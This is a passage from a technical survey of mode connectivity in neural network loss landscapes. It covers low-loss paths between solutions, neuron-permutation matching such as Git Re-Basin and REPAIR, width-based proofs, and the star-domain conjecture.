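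A low-loss path could also connect a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. In one example with larger models of about 50 million parameters, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end and at most 3.55 at the points reported in between. The stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread across directions, rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end, so such paths can connect networks with quite different internal statistics.

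Zhang and colleagues also proved that this connectivity can fail in a narrow network. They constructed a small dataset and a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, and chose a weight decay strength for AdamW and one for Muon. The zero-loss solutions that satisfy AdamW's limit on the size of individual weights lie in a different component from those that satisfy Muon's limit on whole matrices. Every path between the two groups reaches a loss of at least ½, where the loss is half the squared error.

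For wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that each optimizer's set of permitted zero-loss solutions is connected. Whether the two sets touch depends on the weight decay. For Muon, a width of 4P is enough, where P is the number of ways a ReLU neuron can be active on some training examples and inactive on others. Even for 1,000 examples with ten features in general position, P is more than 10²¹. For AdamW, they proved that a sufficient width exists but gave no simple formula for it.

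### How spare neurons connect solutions

Most connectivity theorems depend on a network having more neurons than it strictly needs. The two-unit network shows why. Besides the quarter circle, three straight segments also lead from P to Q at zero loss:

1. Raise a₂ from 0 to 1. This has no effect on the output because b₂ is 0.
2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising b₂ from 0 to 1. The output for x = 1 is b₁ + b₂, which stays at 1.
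3. Lower a₁ from 1 to 0. This has no effect because b₁ is now 0.

Kuditipudi and colleagues extended this idea to deep ReLU networks in 2019. As Zhao and colleagues summarize the result, a low-loss path made of straight segments connects two solutions if both are dropout-stable. Roughly, a network is dropout-stable if removing half the neurons in each layer and rescaling the rest keeps its loss low.

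With one hidden layer, the path from network A to network B starts by gradually reducing to zero the outgoing weights of the half of A's neurons that A can work without. Those neurons then take the incoming weights of the half that B requires. Next, the outgoing weights shift from A's neurons to B's. During this shift, the output is a weighted average of two good outputs, so with a standard loss such as squared error, the loss never exceeds that of the worse one. Finally, the path restores the rest of B, using the same method to move neurons to their proper places where necessary.

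This theorem sets no minimum width based on the amount of data. Researchers can test its condition, dropout stability, in a trained network. A network that needs most of its neurons doesn't meet the condition. Zhao and colleagues cite later work in which wider networks were more dropout-stable.

Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that one spare neuron per layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies of a minimal solution, which is the theorem Entezari and colleagues cite. Draxler and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network that needs two hidden neurons. Without a spare, swapping the two neurons means misclassifying at least one example on the way. With a spare, one can copy the second neuron into it, turn the second neuron into a copy of the first, and then turn the first into a copy of the spare. Before each change, the outgoing weights are moved to a neuron that already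 computes the same function. This only connects copies of one solution, so it doesn't show that two solutions with different functions are connected.

### Width conditions and real networks

Linear networks need little width for their low-loss set to be connected. Freeman and Bruna proved that it is connected at every loss threshold if every hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and the output. The equal-width linear networks that Zhao and colleagues studied, with their 2^(l−1) components, are one neuron per hidden layer too narrow to meet this condition.

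ReLU networks have no such general guarantee. Freeman and Bruna give an example with two hidden neurons and data in two tight clusters. Swapping the neurons gives an equally good solution, but every path between the two solutions passes through a point where both neurons respond to the same direction in the input, and the loss there is at least ½. They argue that any ReLU architecture has a disconnected zero-loss set for some choice of data.

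They still proved an approximate result for one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, with squared error and certain limits on the weights. If two solutions each have a loss of at most λ, some path between them keeps the loss at or below max(λ, ε). The term ε is small when l neurons can do the task on their own and each solution can be compressed into the other m − l. Compression may rotate the neurons by a small angle, which adds an error roughly proportional to that angle. As m grows, ε shrinks at a rate that depends on how smooth the task is, so the theorem doesn't give a single sufficient width.

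According to Zhao and colleagues, Nguyen's 2019 theorem applies to networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as leaky ReLU, whose layers don't get wider after the first hidden layer. If that first layer has more than 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, the set of parameters with loss below any given threshold is connected. Nguyen reduced the requirement to N + 1 neurons in 2021.

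CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem's two versions require over 100,000 and 50,001 neurons, respectively. ResNet-20 has only 16 channels in its first layer, or 16,384 neurons if one counts each of the 32 × 32 image positions separately. The experiments therefore found connections far below the width at which the theorem guarantees them, and in an architecture the theorem doesn't cover.

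Zhao and colleagues take an approach that needs no extra width but connects fewer solutions. If a continuous family of changes preserves a network's function, applying them gradually keeps the loss constant. In the one-unit network, for example, the curve (100^t, 100^(−t)) connects (1, 1) to (100, 0.01). Halfway along, the weights are 10 and 0.1, so their product is still 1.

More generally, if a transformation g turns solution w into another solution, the path is exp(t log g)·w, provided g has a suitable logarithm. Because an exact symmetry preserves the function, such a path can't connect two networks that classify any input differently. Zhao and colleagues also propose approximate symmetries for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The guarantee for these is weak because it allows the output to change by as much as its own size, but in a small experiment the loss was lower on these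 curves than on the straight line.

A zero-loss curve that bends only gently can imply linear mode connectivity (LMC) between its ends. If its curvature is at most κ and its ends are a distance d apart, with κd small, every point on the straight line between them is within about κd²/8 of the zero-loss set. The loss barrier on that line is therefore small when the bend is gentle, as long as the loss doesn't change too steeply.

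### What a path proves

A continuous path with a highest training loss of 0.006 proves that its two ends are in one component of the low-loss set for every ε above 0.006. It does not prove that they are connected at a lower threshold or on another dataset. In practice, researchers measure the loss only at sampled points. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a network with 136 weights whose loss was much higher between the points of a chain than at the points themselves. To check for this, Tian and colleagues measured 50 points between successive networks on some of their paths and found no hidden barriers. Yao and colleagues did the same with 20 points for NanoCLIP, and the highest loss rose by less than 5.3%.

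Connections through curved paths carry over from pair to pair, unlike LMC, so nine paths are enough to put ten networks in one component.

Tian and colleagues suggest that all solutions found by stochastic gradient descent may lie in a single component. Their repeated success in connecting pairs of networks makes this more plausible, at least for small image classifiers, but can't rule out rare exceptions. If 5% of training runs ended in a separate component, a random pair would have a 9.5% chance of having one network in each component, and ten independent pairs would still all be connected about 37% of the time. The pairs also came from ordinary training on the same data, so the results don't show whether networks with deliberately different strategies are connected.

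A failed search for a low-loss path is much weaker evidence than a successful one. On NanoCLIP, Yao and colleagues found a path with a peak loss of 6.69 using one method and a path with a peak loss of 0.09 using another. If they had tried only the first method, the models would have looked disconnected. So far, proofs that no low-loss path exists cover only special cases, such as Zhang and colleagues' network with two hidden neurons.

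## Neuron permutations and the single-basin conjecture

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a high barrier, even when a curved low-loss path joins them. In the two-unit network, the barrier between P and Q came entirely from the order of the neurons. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that neuron order also explains the barriers between much larger trained networks. If they are right, most solutions that training finds lie in one basin once their neurons are put in matching order.

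### Why the order of neurons doesn't matter

A permutation matrix Π has a single 1 in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by Π reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose Πᵀ restores the original order, so ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix. Because φ acts on each number separately, reordering before or after applying φ gives the same result, so Πφ(v) = φ(Πv).

To reorder the neurons of a hidden layer, replace W_ℓ with ΠW_ℓ, b_ℓ with Πb_ℓ, and the next layer's weights W_{ℓ+1} with W_{ℓ+1}Πᵀ. The next layer then computes

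W_{ℓ+1}Πᵀφ(ΠW_ℓz_ℓ + Πb_ℓ) = W_{ℓ+1}ΠᵀΠφ(W_ℓz_ℓ + b_ℓ) = W_{ℓ+1}φ(W_ℓz_ℓ + b_ℓ),

which is what it computed before. Suppose two ReLU neurons have incoming weights (2, 0) and (1, 3) and outgoing weights 4 and 5. For the input (1, 1), the neurons give 2 and 4, and the output is 4·2 + 5·4 = 28. After a swap, the same sum appears in the other order, 5·4 + 4·2.

A layer of width n has n! orderings, which is about 10^158 for the digit network's 100 hidden neurons and about 10^1,166 for a layer of 512. One can reorder each layer independently, so the counts multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at about 10^35,160 for VGG-16, compared with perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. In a ResNet, layers that feed the same bypass connection have to share one ordering, which lowers the count, but ResNet-50 still has about 10^55,109 copies of every solution.

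Training is equally likely to reach any of these copies, since the initial weights are drawn at random without regard to neuron order. Even if two runs learned exactly the same neurons, they would almost certainly have them in different orders.

Zhao and colleagues prove that reordering neurons can connect any two zero-loss solutions of a linear network whose layers all have the same width, if that width is at least two. Without reordering, no zero-loss path connects some of these solutions, because the zero-loss set has separate components that differ in the signs of the weight matrices' determinants. Swapping two neurons flips the signs of the determinants of the two adjacent weight matrices, so some reordering moves any solution into the same component as any other. The path between them may still have to be curved.

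### What the conjecture states

Informally, Entezari and colleagues conjecture that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set whose members can all be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Their formal version states that there is a width h such that, for every feedforward network at least that wide, there exist

- a set S of weight settings, and
- a rule that assigns a reordering π_θ to each θ in S,

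with B(π_θ₁(θ₁), θ₂) ≈ 0 for all θ₁ and θ₂ in S. A solution found by stochastic gradient descent must also lie in S with high probability.

The conjecture doesn't specify a value for h, so a barrier in a narrow network doesn't refute it. A solution constructed by hand doesn't refute it either, because S only has to contain the solutions that training is likely to reach. Entezari and colleagues leave out the rescaling of ReLU neurons because stochastic gradient descent tends to settle on balanced weights.

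The formal version is probably stronger than intended. It reorders only θ₁, and the reordering π_θ₁ can't depend on θ₂. Since training is equally likely to produce θ₂ with its neurons in any order, such a reordering is no better on average than none. Taken literally, the formula would therefore require most pairs of wide networks to be linearly connected with no reordering. The informal version avoids this by reordering both networks. Most experiments test a still weaker claim, that each pair has a reordering that works for that pair. Sharma and colleagues raise the separate question of whether one reordering can work for many networks at once.

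### The first evidence

Even 16 neurons have about 2 × 10^13 possible orderings, so Entezari and colleagues couldn't try them all and made an indirect comparison instead. They made copies of a trained network with the neurons randomly reordered. The conjecture's informal version holds for these copies by construction, because undoing the reordering removes every barrier. They then compared the barriers among the copies with those among networks trained from different random starts to see whether they were similar.

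The two groups were very similar in a comparison of more than 3,000 trained networks. In both, the barrier between shallow networks rose with width up to about the size needed to fit the training data, then fell. Adding layers raised the barrier steeply. For independently trained networks on CIFAR-10, the training barrier was 0.49 with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and 0.90 with VGG-16.

This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because two groups can have equally high barriers for different reasons. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the resemblance would also appear if independently trained networks had barriers between them that no reordering of their neurons could remove.

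Entezari and colleagues also searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, a form of random trial and error. The search found orderings that removed the barrier entirely for some pairs of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, including pairs with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. It didn't help with VGG or ResNet networks, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those pairs had no suitable ordering or the search had missed one.

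They also proved a theorem about untrained networks with one hidden layer, d inputs and h hidden neurons. With high probability, some reordering of the hidden neurons keeps the interpolated network's output within roughly h^(−1/(2d+4)) of the corresponding mix of the two networks' outputs. This bound shrinks very slowly as h grows. With the digit network's 784 inputs, halving the bound takes about 2^1572 times as many hidden neurons.

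### How Git Re-Basin matches neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three matching methods that are far more efficient than random search. They keep network A fixed and reorder network B.

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. The program runs training examples through both networks and records every neuron's output. For each layer, it then finds the ordering of B's neurons that minimizes the sum of squared differences between paired neurons' outputs. This is equivalent to scoring each possible pair by the product of the two outputs, summed over all examples, and choosing the ordering with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. The program can solve each layer separately.

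Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the ordering of B's neurons that minimizes the squared distance between A's weights and B's, ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖². Reordering doesn't change the length of θ_B, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product of θ_A and π(θ_B).

With a single hidden layer, this too is a linear assignment problem, and a small one can be solved by hand. Suppose each network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, with no biases. The table lists each neuron's two incoming weights, then its outgoing weight. The score of a pair of neurons is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights. For A1 and B1, this is 3·3 + 1·0 + 1·1 = 10.

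| | B1: (3, 0), 1 | B2: (1, 3), 1 | B3: (0, 1), −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (3, 1), 1 | 10 | 7 | −1 |
| A2: (2, 0), 1 | 7 | 3 | −2 |
| A3: (0, 2), −2 | −2 | 4 | 6 |

Greedy matching, which takes the highest available score each time, pairs A1 with B1, A3 with B3 and A2 with B2, for a total of 10 + 6 + 3 = 19. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 7 + 7 + 6 = 20, the best total of the six possible orderings. This ordering makes the squared distance between the two networks' weights 10, compared with 12 for the greedy matching. So B's first two neurons should swap places, even though A1 and B1 are the highest-scoring pair.

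Deeper networks are harder because the layers depend on one another. A neuron's incoming weights appear in the order of the previous layer's neurons, so reordering that layer changes the scores in this one. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best ordering of all layers together is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee even an answer within a fixed factor of the best, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. They therefore improve one layer at a time:

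1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Compute the table of scores for that layer, which is W_ℓ^A Π_{ℓ−1}(W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}^A)ᵀ Π_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}^B. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights.
4. Solve the assignment problem and reorder the layer accordingly.
5. Go through the other layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

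No step can lower the total score, so the procedure always stops, though not necessarily at the best ordering. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. Repeated passes over the layers are essential. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the averaged network was about 7% accurate after one pass and 51% accurate when the procedure stopped.

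The third method learns the ordering by gradient descent. Orderings are discrete, so one can't move gradually from one to another. The program gets around this with an auxiliary weight setting θ̃, which is free to take any value and starts at θ_A:

1. Use weight matching to find the reordered copy of B closest to θ̃.
2. Average this copy with A and compute the loss of the result.
3. Compute the gradient as if θ̃ had been in the average instead of the reordered copy, and move θ̃ a short step downhill.
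4. Repeat until the ordering settles.

This gave the lowest barriers but required much more computation. Weight matching came surprisingly close, considering that it never uses the data.

### Where matching works and where it fails

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a barrier remained after weight matching at the standard width, but it shrank as the networks got wider and vanished at 32 times the standard width. This was the first demonstration of a zero barrier between independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%.

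Ainsworth and colleagues matched pairs of simple fully connected networks at successive stages of training and found high barriers early on, which gradually shrank. The early barriers may be due to the matching methods rather than the networks. Ainsworth and colleagues report that *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (Benzing, Schug and colleagues, 2022) applied an ordering found at the end of training to the initial weights, and that it connected those as well. If so, a good ordering existed from the start, but the early weights contained too little information for the matching methods to find it.

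Benzing and colleagues are less optimistic about convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because they found notable loss barriers between these networks even after reordering their neurons. With high learning rates, stochastic gradient descent seemed to find solutions that differed by more than neuron order.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect linearly. The task is to label points in the square [−1, 1]² as positive when x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons. Network A checks x₂ in the first hidden layer and x₁ in the second, while network B checks them in the opposite order. Both compute the same function on the square, −φ(x₁) − φ(−x₂), where φ is the ReLU. This function is zero for positive points and negative for the rest.

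Each hidden layer has two orderings, so B has four versions, and there is a barrier between each of them and A. In B's original order, for example, the two networks have exactly opposite weights in both hidden layers, so the weights cancel at the midpoint and the averaged network outputs −1 for every input.

These networks were designed by hand, so they don't contradict the conjecture. They show that it depends on something about stochastic gradient descent, because the architecture alone doesn't guarantee connected solutions. They also show that two networks can behave the same even when a barrier remains between them after the best possible matching.

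Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures in some ordinary training runs: VGG networks on MNIST, simple MNIST networks trained with too low a learning rate for stochastic gradient descent or too high a one for Adam (another optimizer), and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings. They acknowledge that such failures can't disprove the conjecture, since nobody can check all the orderings of a realistic network. They guess that permutations are only part of the explanation, and that narrow networks may be related by more general linear transformations.

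### Variance collapse and its repair

In 2020, Singh and Jaggi used a more flexible kind of matching on two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and still found a barrier of 16 percentage points in accuracy. It was unclear why Ainsworth and colleagues did so much better. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found that the difference had little to do with the matching. They describe a problem in averaged networks called variance collapse, in which neurons respond less and less to differences between inputs.

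Consider a matched pair of neurons in the first layer. Let X_A and X_B be the values they compute before φ, viewed as random quantities that vary from input to input. The corresponding neuron in the averaged network computes (X_A + X_B)/2. If X_A and X_B have the same variance v and correlation ρ, the variance of this average is

½(1 + ρ)v.

With perfect matches, ρ is 1 and the variance doesn't change. But Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.7v, a loss of 30%. The formula is exact only for the first layer, though the losses should compound in later ones. If every layer lost 30%, the variance would fall more than tenfold in seven layers. Consistent with this, the variance in an averaged network with 35 layers was close to zero by the last layer, so the network gave nearly the same output for every input.

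Their correction, REPAIR, restores each neuron's usual range without any further gradient descent:

1. Measure the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's values in both original networks.
2. Set targets for the interpolated network. At a fraction λ of the way from A to B, the target standard deviation is (1−λ) times A's plus λ times B's, and likewise for the mean.
3. Run about 5,000 training examples through the interpolated network to find its actual means and standard deviations.
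4. Rescale and shift each neuron's values to hit the targets, and fold these changes into its weights and bias.

In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation has shrunk by a factor of √0.7, so the correction multiplies the neuron's values by about 1.2.

The correction raised accuracy halfway between two matched ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the originals. Simple MNIST networks with up to 27 layers exceeded 90% accuracy after averaging, up from 6 layers without the correction. On ImageNet, where averaged networks had scored below 1%, ResNet-50 reached 56.5% and a version twice as wide reached 64.2%, but barriers of 20.1 and 12.9 points remained.

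Jordan and colleagues also explain the earlier discrepancy. Standard ResNets use batch normalization, which, after training, rescales each neuron by a fixed amount. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it in their CIFAR-10 networks with layer normalization, which recomputes the scale for every input and so partly undoes the collapse. At eight times the standard width, the midpoint between two matched ResNet-20 networks had an accuracy of 90.3% with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. REPAIR raised these accuracies to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

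Matching and REPAIR also work on networks trained on different data. Jordan and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Git Re-Basin* that divides CIFAR-100 between two networks. One network trained on 80% of the images from the first 50 classes and 20% of those from the rest, and the other trained on the remaining images. The best interpolated network had a test loss of 1.30 on all the classes, lower than that of either original network.

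However, the networks corrected by REPAIR no longer lie on the straight line between A and the reordered B, so they don't establish linear mode connectivity in the strict sense, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a low-loss curve close to that line.

### Proofs for wide networks

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, explain why matching should get easier with width. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its weights, so a layer is a cloud of points. The argument has four steps:

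1. If the neurons of both networks are independent draws from one distribution, the two clouds are random samples of the same thing.
2. As the number of points grows, one can pair up the two clouds so that partners lie very close together.
3. When partners are nearly equal, interpolation barely changes the hidden neurons, and the output moves almost in proportion to λ from one network's output to the other's.
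4. With a convex loss, such as squared error, the loss of a mixed output is at most the same mix of the two losses, so almost no barrier remains.

The hard part is justifying independence, because training makes neurons influence one another. For networks with one hidden layer, Ferbach and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that neurons evolve almost independently when the layer is very wide and the training steps are very small. Their theorem assumes the two networks start from independent draws of the same distribution and train for the same time. The data and initial weights must be bounded, and φ must be bounded and smooth enough, which rules out ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues describe a way to relax this. Then for any tolerance and any probability below 1, there is a width N_min above which networks trained with small enough steps (how small depends on the width) meet the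 tolerance with that probability after a suitable reordering.

For deep networks, Ferbach and colleagues assume that the neurons in each layer are independent. This is true of random initial weights, but nobody has shown it for trained deep networks. Their result also requires enormous widths. To get an error of about ε, each layer needs roughly (1/ε)^m neurons, where m is the required width of the layer before it. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first hidden layer needs 100,000 neurons and the second needs 10^100,000. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that this growth rate is unavoidable for matching independent neurons spread over all dimensions.

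The theorem for deep networks therefore covers untrained, impossibly wide networks, whereas the experiments succeed with trained networks of moderate width. A plausible reason is that training concentrates the weights near a few directions. Points near a low-dimensional surface are much easier to pair up, so the networks need less width. Ferbach and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained at different learning rates. Barriers were generally higher where the weights or activations being matched spread over more dimensions, though the pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate.

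Zhan, Li and Wu's *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. As the learning network gets wider, the barrier left after reordering neurons falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

### Ordinary and extreme widths

The most recent measurements confirm that the barrier remaining after matching depends heavily on width. At each of several widths, Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, formed 50 pairs and applied weight matching. Large barriers remained at the standard width and at twice that width. Weight matching may have missed better neuron orderings, but no one has yet shown that independently trained ResNet-20 networks of standard width share a basin.

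In wider networks, Kiss and colleagues found that accuracy rises slightly near the ends of the line, and *BUMP* is named after this rise. They used the training data to choose points near the ends, and the table shows the average change in test accuracy there, in percentage points.

| Width | Matched pairs | Unmatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times standard | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| 8 times standard | +0.12 | −0.04 |
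| 16 times standard | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The rise was larger earlier in training. For the widest networks, it was 0.73 points after 60 of the 250 passes through the data. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no gain, so the direction towards another trained network matters. But the improved network doesn't seem to reproduce that network's particular predictions. Of the roughly 60 test images per pair that it newly classified correctly, the other network's top prediction matched on about 41, and an unrelated third network's matched on about 39.

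At extreme widths, matching may be unnecessary. When Ito and colleagues applied weight matching to image classifiers 16 or 32 times the standard width, the average accuracy barrier rose from 1.3 to 7.0 points for VGG-11 and from 2.7 to 5.1 points for ResNet-20. Each figure comes from only three pairs of networks and varies a lot, so this doesn't show that matching does harm. But accuracy also stayed high when the neurons were shuffled at random before averaging, which suggests that averaging these networks doesn't require their neurons to correspond. This is close to what the formal conjecture requires when taken literally.

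They attribute this to the networks barely interfering with each other. Most neurons in a very wide network are nearly inactive, and the active ones in two networks seldom coincide. P and Q are an extreme case. Each uses a neuron that is inactive in the other, so the output between them is (1−λ)² + λ². More generally, Ito and colleagues found that the output of layer ℓ in the averaged network is close to (1−λ)^ℓ times A's output plus λ^ℓ times B's. The signal shrinks with depth, but the predictions are nearly those of the two networks combined.

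This depends on how the networks were trained. Ito and colleagues mostly used strong weight decay, which encourages the pattern of few active neurons. When they reduced it from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers appeared between the wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks. A low barrier between very wide networks therefore doesn't prove that they learned the same neurons in a different order, because their average can contain both networks side by side.

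## Pairwise matching versus one common basin

Most matching experiments reorder the units of one network to match one other network. They don't show whether all solutions fit in one basin, because network B might need one ordering to match network A and a different one to match network C. For all three to share a basin, each needs a single ordering that works with both of the others.

### Weak and strong connectivity

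Sharma and colleagues separate these claims. Let F be a set of trained networks, and let π(B) be network B after a reordering π of its neurons.

- Weak linear connectivity holds on F if every pair A and B has a reordering π_AB for which A and π_AB(B) are linearly connected. This reordering can depend on both networks.
- Strong linear connectivity holds on F if each network A has one reordering π_A, the same for all partners, such that π_A(A) and π_B(B) are linearly connected for every pair.

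Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. Reordering two networks in the same way doesn't change the barrier between them, so one can undo π_A on both. This returns A to its original order and leaves B in the order π_A⁻¹π_B.

The converse can fail because pairwise matchings can conflict. Suppose networks A, B and C each have two hidden neurons with equal outgoing weights, and each neuron's incoming weights form a unit vector in the plane. A's vectors point at 0° and 180°, B's at 60° and 240°, and C's at 120° and 300°. Weight matching pairs vectors that are 60° apart, so it matches A's 0° neuron with B's 60° neuron, B's 60° neuron with C's 120° neuron, and C's 120° neuron with A's 180° neuron. Following the matchings from A to B to C and back to A therefore swaps A's two neurons, so no choice of one ordering per network agrees with all three matchings.

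Strong connectivity is necessary for a single convex basin, but not sufficient. It guarantees low loss along the straight lines between trained networks, but not along the lines between points on those lines.

Proofs about matching mostly concern weak connectivity. Zhan and colleagues show that, as the width m of their one-hidden-layer networks grows, the barrier after matching eventually falls in proportion to 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. This is much faster than the rate in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, but the result still covers only two networks at a time.

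### One ordering for a whole training run

Sharma and colleagues also tested a claim of intermediate strength, that one ordering can match two whole sequences of networks. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and saved copies during training. They found an ordering from the final weights and applied it to all the earlier copies. With this reordering, the error barrier was 3 to 8 percentage points at every stage of training, compared with around 70 points between the finished networks without it. The reduced barrier is still above Frankle and colleagues' 2-point cutoff.

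Sharma and colleagues also tested the same ordering of neurons on close relatives of the two networks. They branched new copies off each run and trained them on the data in a different order. Copies that branched off after about five passes through the data ended up linearly connected to others from the same run. From that point on, the ordering that matched the two original networks also matched their branches. One ordering can therefore join two families of networks, but each family comes from a single random start, so the experiment doesn't test a third independent network.

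Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on networks that they had pruned in rounds. Each round removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and trains again. The ordering found for the full networks gave lower barriers between the pruned networks than an ordering computed from the pruned networks themselves. The same ordering also let them transfer A's pruning pattern to B. They reordered B's neurons to match A's, removed the weights in B that corresponded to those pruned from A, and retrained B. B regained the full network's accuracy for up to 12 rounds of pruning, when about 7% of the weights remained. Without reordering, B fell short of that accuracy at every pruning level. Matched neurons seem to have similar functions in the two networks, but this too is evidence about pairs.

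### Matching three or more networks

To test strong connectivity directly, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, reordered the neurons of A and B separately to match C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. If one ordering per network were enough, and matching to C found it, this barrier should be low. It shrank as VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks got wider, but stayed much higher than when they matched A and B directly. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that strong connectivity holds for very wide networks. The remaining barrier doesn't refute this, because the matching methods may have missed better orderings.

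Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, in *C2M3*, found the same conflict as in the example with arrows. They used Git Re-Basin to match A to B, B to C and C back to A, then applied the three reorderings to A in turn. The resulting copy of A was about 41 units from the original in weight space, with a barrier between them.

One method reorders the neurons of each network once, into a common order. To map network A's order to B's, it applies A's reordering and then reverses B's. Mapping from one network through any others and back therefore returns every neuron to its original position. This consistency is built into the method, so it is not evidence of a common basin. That evidence has to come from how well the averaged network performs.

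Crisostomi and colleagues averaged five independently trained ResNet-20 networks of twice the standard width on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging gave 10% test accuracy, no better than guessing. With REPAIR, Git Re-Basin's procedure for several networks reached 50% and the common order reached 69%. A single ResNet-20 usually exceeds 90%, so these five networks were still far from sharing a basin. The average of 20 simple networks trained on MNIST, however, stayed above 98%. With three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the barrier vanished at 16 times the standard width, the widest they tried.

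The choice of reference network can also matter a great deal. When five ResNet-20 networks of four times the standard width were matched to one of the five and averaged, the average had a test accuracy of 78% to 79% for four choices of reference and 65% for the fifth. Averaging in the common order gave 79%. If the matchings had placed all five networks in one convex basin, the choice of reference should have made little difference.

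The best evidence for a common convex basin comes from Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*. They show that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one basin, then extend the gradient-based search from *Git Re-Basin* to search for all the orderings together. The average of the reordered networks had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs were small. The loss surface around the average also became flatter as they added networks. The networks tested were therefore strongly connected, and their average was also good, which strong connectivity alone doesn't guarantee.

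### A central solution

A set is a star domain if it has a center, meaning a point that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays in the set. In a convex set, every point is a center. The chain of three weights, with loss (w₁w₂w₃)², has a zero-loss set that is a star domain but is not convex. This set consists of every point where at least one weight is zero. The solutions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are not linearly connected, because their midpoint (½, 1, ½) has loss 1/16. But the origin is a center, because a weight that is zero at a solution stays zero along the straight line from that solution to the origin.

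Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, conjecture that solutions usually form a star domain in networks too narrow to have a convex basin. Let h be the smallest width at which the solutions form a convex set after their neurons are reordered. The paper proposes that there is a constant α between 0 and 1 such that, in networks wider than αh, some solution θ* is very likely to be a center of the star domain. Every other solution that stochastic gradient descent finds can then be reordered so that there is almost no barrier between it and θ*.

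Their search for a center resembles Garipov and colleagues' search for a bend, but with many fixed networks instead of two:

1. Train a set of source networks independently and start with a candidate center θ.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, use weight matching to reorder every source network to match θ.
3. For each batch, pick a random source network and a random point on the line between it and θ.
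4. Compute the loss at that point and move θ to lower it.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they used 50 source networks and found a center with essentially no barrier to any of them. Since the search had optimized the lines from the center to these networks, a better test was on five other networks that it had not used. The table compares the barriers between the center and such held-out networks with the barriers between ordinary matched pairs. All figures are averages for training loss.

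| Network and data | Loss: ordinary network | Loss: center | Barrier: ordinary pair | Barrier: center to held-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.281 | 0.336 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4.634 | 1.729 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

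Barriers to the center are consistently lower than barriers to another ordinary network, but most are still far from zero. At a threshold of ε = 0.1, the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit a star domain, but the DenseNet center is not in the low-loss set. For residual networks of eight times the standard width, the barrier was about 0.004 to the center and only 0.012 between ordinary pairs, so a convex basin describes these networks almost as well. Barriers to held-out networks were still falling when Sonthalia and colleagues stopped at 50 source networks for lack of computing power, so better centers may exist.

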